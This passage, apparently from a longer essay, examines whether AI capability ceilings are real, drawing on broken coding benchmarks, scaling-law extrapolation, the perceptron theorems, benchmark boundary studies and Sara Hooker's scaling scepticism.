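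Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the test. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the real maximum.

Some scores were also too high. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Further gains would partly have measured how well a model remembered the answers.

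Other tests showed no such slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.0 to 156.2 between August 2025 and February 2026, close to the usual pace since late 2024.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. But some had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, so faulty tests can exaggerate progress as well as hide it.

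### Investment, recipe and objective

Raschka asked OpenAI for a chart with training compute in place of dates, which would show whether a pause in investment caused a flat stretch. A lab can also check with less compute by training a series of small models using its current method and seeing whether their losses still follow the scaling law.

Recipes are harder to rule out because there are so many. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) cautions that making a model bigger and giving it more compute is less straightforward than people now assume. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. With the usual set-up, the best rate gets smaller as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed that wider networks could do worse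 for this reason alone. When they rescaled the set-up so that one rate suited every width, the wider networks did better.

A fair test of the objective keeps the network and the examples the same and changes only what training rewards. The path-star graph experiment did this, and GPT-2 Large failed with ordinary next-token training but succeeded when it had to predict the whole path at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, but that comparison is less controlled because the information changed along with the objective. Reinforcement learning also gave o3 new practice problems and a checker that had the answers.

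### Missing information and missing computation

Suppose a model has to predict three long strings of digits. The first comes from rolls of a fair ten-sided die, the second from a cryptographic random number generator using a secret key, and the third from the digits of π, starting at the millionth.

A typical language model that answers immediately will give each digit a probability of about 0.1 on all three strings, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, per digit. A larger model will do no better, so the three loss curves will be equally flat.

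For the die, 2.303 is a ceiling of possibility, as ln 2 is for coin tosses, because the earlier rolls contain no information about the next one. We can confirm that information is missing by adding a record of the rolls to be predicted to the prompt, which reduces the loss almost to zero.

The generator's key completely determines its digits, so in principle a predictor could try every key until one reproduced the string. If the generator is as secure as its designers intend, no procedure could find the key in a practical amount of time, so the predictor is limited by computation.

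The flat curve for π was a ceiling of method. A short program can calculate any digit of π, so a model that recognised the string and ran the program would have a loss near zero.

Ordinary text contains all three kinds of difficulty. A stranger's phone number is like the die, a well-encrypted message is like the generator, and the answer to a long sum is like π. The irreducible loss in a scaling law includes everything that the models in the experiment couldn't learn to predict, so some of it may come from text that a different method could predict, like the digits of π.

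Some computational limits hold for every possible method, including any that a model could learn through training. For example, sorting ten items by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because the items have 3,628,800 possible orders and 21 comparisons with two outcomes each can distinguish only 2,097,152.

Impossibility theorems usually prove less than people expect. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play a generalised form of chess perfectly grows faster than any fixed power of the board's width. This is a true ceiling of possibility, but it applies to perfect play on ever larger boards, and programs can still beat every human player on the ordinary board.

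### A true theorem that people read too widely

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, was an early neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold. This form can't learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

To prove that a single perceptron can't compute exclusive or, call its weights w₁ and w₂ and its threshold t. It has to output yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It has to output no when both are off, so t ≥ 0, and no when both are on, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition.

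Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied perceptrons that look at an image through a set of fixed detectors, each covering some of the image's points, and then take a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole image. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows.

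These theorems are still true, and more data or training can't get around them. But they apply to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and many people took them as limits on neural networks in general. A second layer is enough to solve the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first.

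Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but their "intuitive judgment", which they had not proved, was that the extension would be sterile. Interest in neural networks fell in the following years, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers to solve problems including the two-input one. Today's language models learn by the same method.

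The limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass are real, but they too can be mistaken for limits on what is possible. A transformer that writes out its working can compute things it couldn't in one pass, much as a perceptron with a second layer could compute functions that a single-layer one couldn't.

### Why a fitted curve can't settle the matter

Researchers often estimate a ceiling by fitting a curve to past results and reading off where it levels off. This works badly while most of the rise is still to come. A common S-shaped curve is

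score = A/(1 + c × e^(−kt))

Here t is time in years, A is the upper limit, c sets the starting level, and k sets the speed. The next table compares a curve that approaches 100% (c = 49, k = 0.693) with one that approaches only 40% (c = 19, k = 0.777).

| Year | Limit of 100% | Limit of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
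| 8 | 83.9% | 38.5% |

For the first three years, the curves stay within half a point of each other. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 8% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so nobody could tell which curve the results were following. By year 5, the curves differ by more than 10 points.

Waiting until the curve bends makes the limit easier to estimate, but it is still the limit of one method on one test. The irreducible loss in a scaling law also depends on the data and the kind of model. Even with the same data and models, refitting the Chinchilla law changed the estimate by more than a hundredfold increase in compute would have reduced the loss. A scaling law fitted to models that can't calculate π would put the minimum loss on its digits at 2.303 nats per digit, while one fitted to models that can would put it near zero.

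The losses of OpenAI's models show how a simple extrapolation can go wrong. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023, and Cotra and Denain put the average fall before 2026 at 0.022 a year. At that rate, the loss would have been about 0.83 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 by then, a level the old trend would have reached only at the end of 2029.

A forecaster in 2025 might have done even worse. The loss fell by only about 0.004 a year from GPT-4 to o3, and extending that trend gives about 0.895.

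The trend since the 2026 break is no safer to extend than the one before it. Loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since the break, and a straight line at that rate would reach zero before the end of 2031. At zero loss, a model would predict with certainty everything that OpenAI's programmers write.

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two versions of the idea that scale improves models. In the weak version, error falls as a power law of compute, a claim that experiments can refute. In the strong version, new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong version unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

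According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast is somewhat hard to refute because it doesn't list the tasks a model should be able to do at that loss. The opposite claim, that prediction will never produce understanding, is just as hard to refute unless its supporters name something a predictor will never do.

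### Ceilings that stayed and one that moved

A better approach is to fit a curve to one generation of models and check whether the next generation stays below it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this on six benchmarks with about 7,000 open-weight models.

One study estimated how high a score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, below which 98% of models should fall. It divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. If the curve had not changed between periods, about 2% of the newer models should score above it.

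| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition problems | 54% | Kept moving up |

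On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above it. The pattern held when the team tested another 2,400 models, some from as late as March 2026. Mathematics scores rose mainly for models with a lot of compute.

The mathematics boundary was therefore a ceiling of method, though memorised answers could explain some of the rise. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 leading models for signs of leaked answers to a different test, the 2025 AIME. They found no clear sign, but could have missed a modest effect.

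The boundary was stable in that newer models did no better with the same compute, though more compute still raised the score. A stable boundary is weaker evidence than a moving one. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the boundary.

How the leaderboard scores its tests may also matter. For the four stable benchmarks, it compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot write out its reasoning. For MATH and IFEval, the model writes an answer. The stable ceilings may partly be limits on answering in one pass, which reinforcement learning on long reasoning would do little to raise. Running the same models on the same questions with written reasoning would test this.

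### Sara Hooker's case that scaling is losing force

Sara Hooker was head of Cohere Labs and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. In a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she asked whether bigger is always better. She went further in a 2025 essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain.

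Hooker's main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports two of her examples: Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She also finds the trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss.

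The models in these comparisons differ in more than size. The larger models are older, and their developers used different data and methods. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, as published figures for three of the models show. The last column gives the results from the original Chinchilla law, followed by those from its refit.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
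|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.94 or 2.02 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.96 or 2.00 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 or 1.93 |

Llama-3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. Although BLOOM is 22 times as large, the scaling law predicts that the two will perform about equally well, so a small model beating BLOOM is hardly evidence against scaling. Falcon is a better example for Hooker because it used five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B and should have had a clearly lower loss. Better data, methods or post-training must have made up the difference for Llama-3 8B.

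Comparing models of different sizes from the same developer and generation holds the method constant. Meta trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3 on the same collection of text. After post-training, the 70B model scored 82.0% on MMLU and the 8B model scored 68.4%, so the extra size and compute still helped.

Zhang and colleagues tested Hooker's leaderboard trend and found that it depends on the task. They estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. On MATH Level 5, this score rose from 3% to 94%, which leaves larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. The effect of size grew over time on both tests. If their formula uses natural logarithms, ten times as many parameters would now raise a score of 52% on MMLU-Pro to about 76%.

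The leaderboard probably also overstates how good small models are. Fine-tuning them takes little compute, so people submit many variants, and the best of a thousand attempts will look better than the best of ten.

Hooker is right that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, and that forecasts of particular skills are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. Her evidence also shows that 8-billion-parameter models in 2023 were limited by their methods, but it doesn't show that more compute has stopped helping a lab that keeps its method fixed.

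### What a human example proves

People often argue that a task is possible for a machine because humans can do it. If a person can learn a new board game from a page of rules, then some physical system can do so with the information and computation a person has. This rules out a ceiling of possibility for systems with the same inputs, so anyone who still thinks no machine could do it has to explain what a brain has that a machine could never have.

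The human example proves much less about next-token prediction. A child begins life with a brain shaped by evolution, and can see and touch things, act on them and watch what happens. Human understanding therefore doesn't show that text alone contains enough information, or that training a transformer to predict text would find whatever method the brain uses.

By Sutskever's estimate, the largest training sets of 2024 contained about ten thousand times as many words as a person hears in a lifetime, so learning language clearly doesn't require that much text. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, too little to store the missing text, though it may encode a very good way of learning. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to limit present methods than to limit what is possible, unless people learn mostly from sight and touch.

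We can't use human performance to set a target for prediction loss. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at next-token prediction than even a small version of GPT-3. Those people understood what they were reading far better than the model did, so understanding doesn't require a low loss, and a model can match human loss without understanding what it reads as well as people do.

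Human failure at a task doesn't prove that the task is impossible either. Nobody can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head in a second, and mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.
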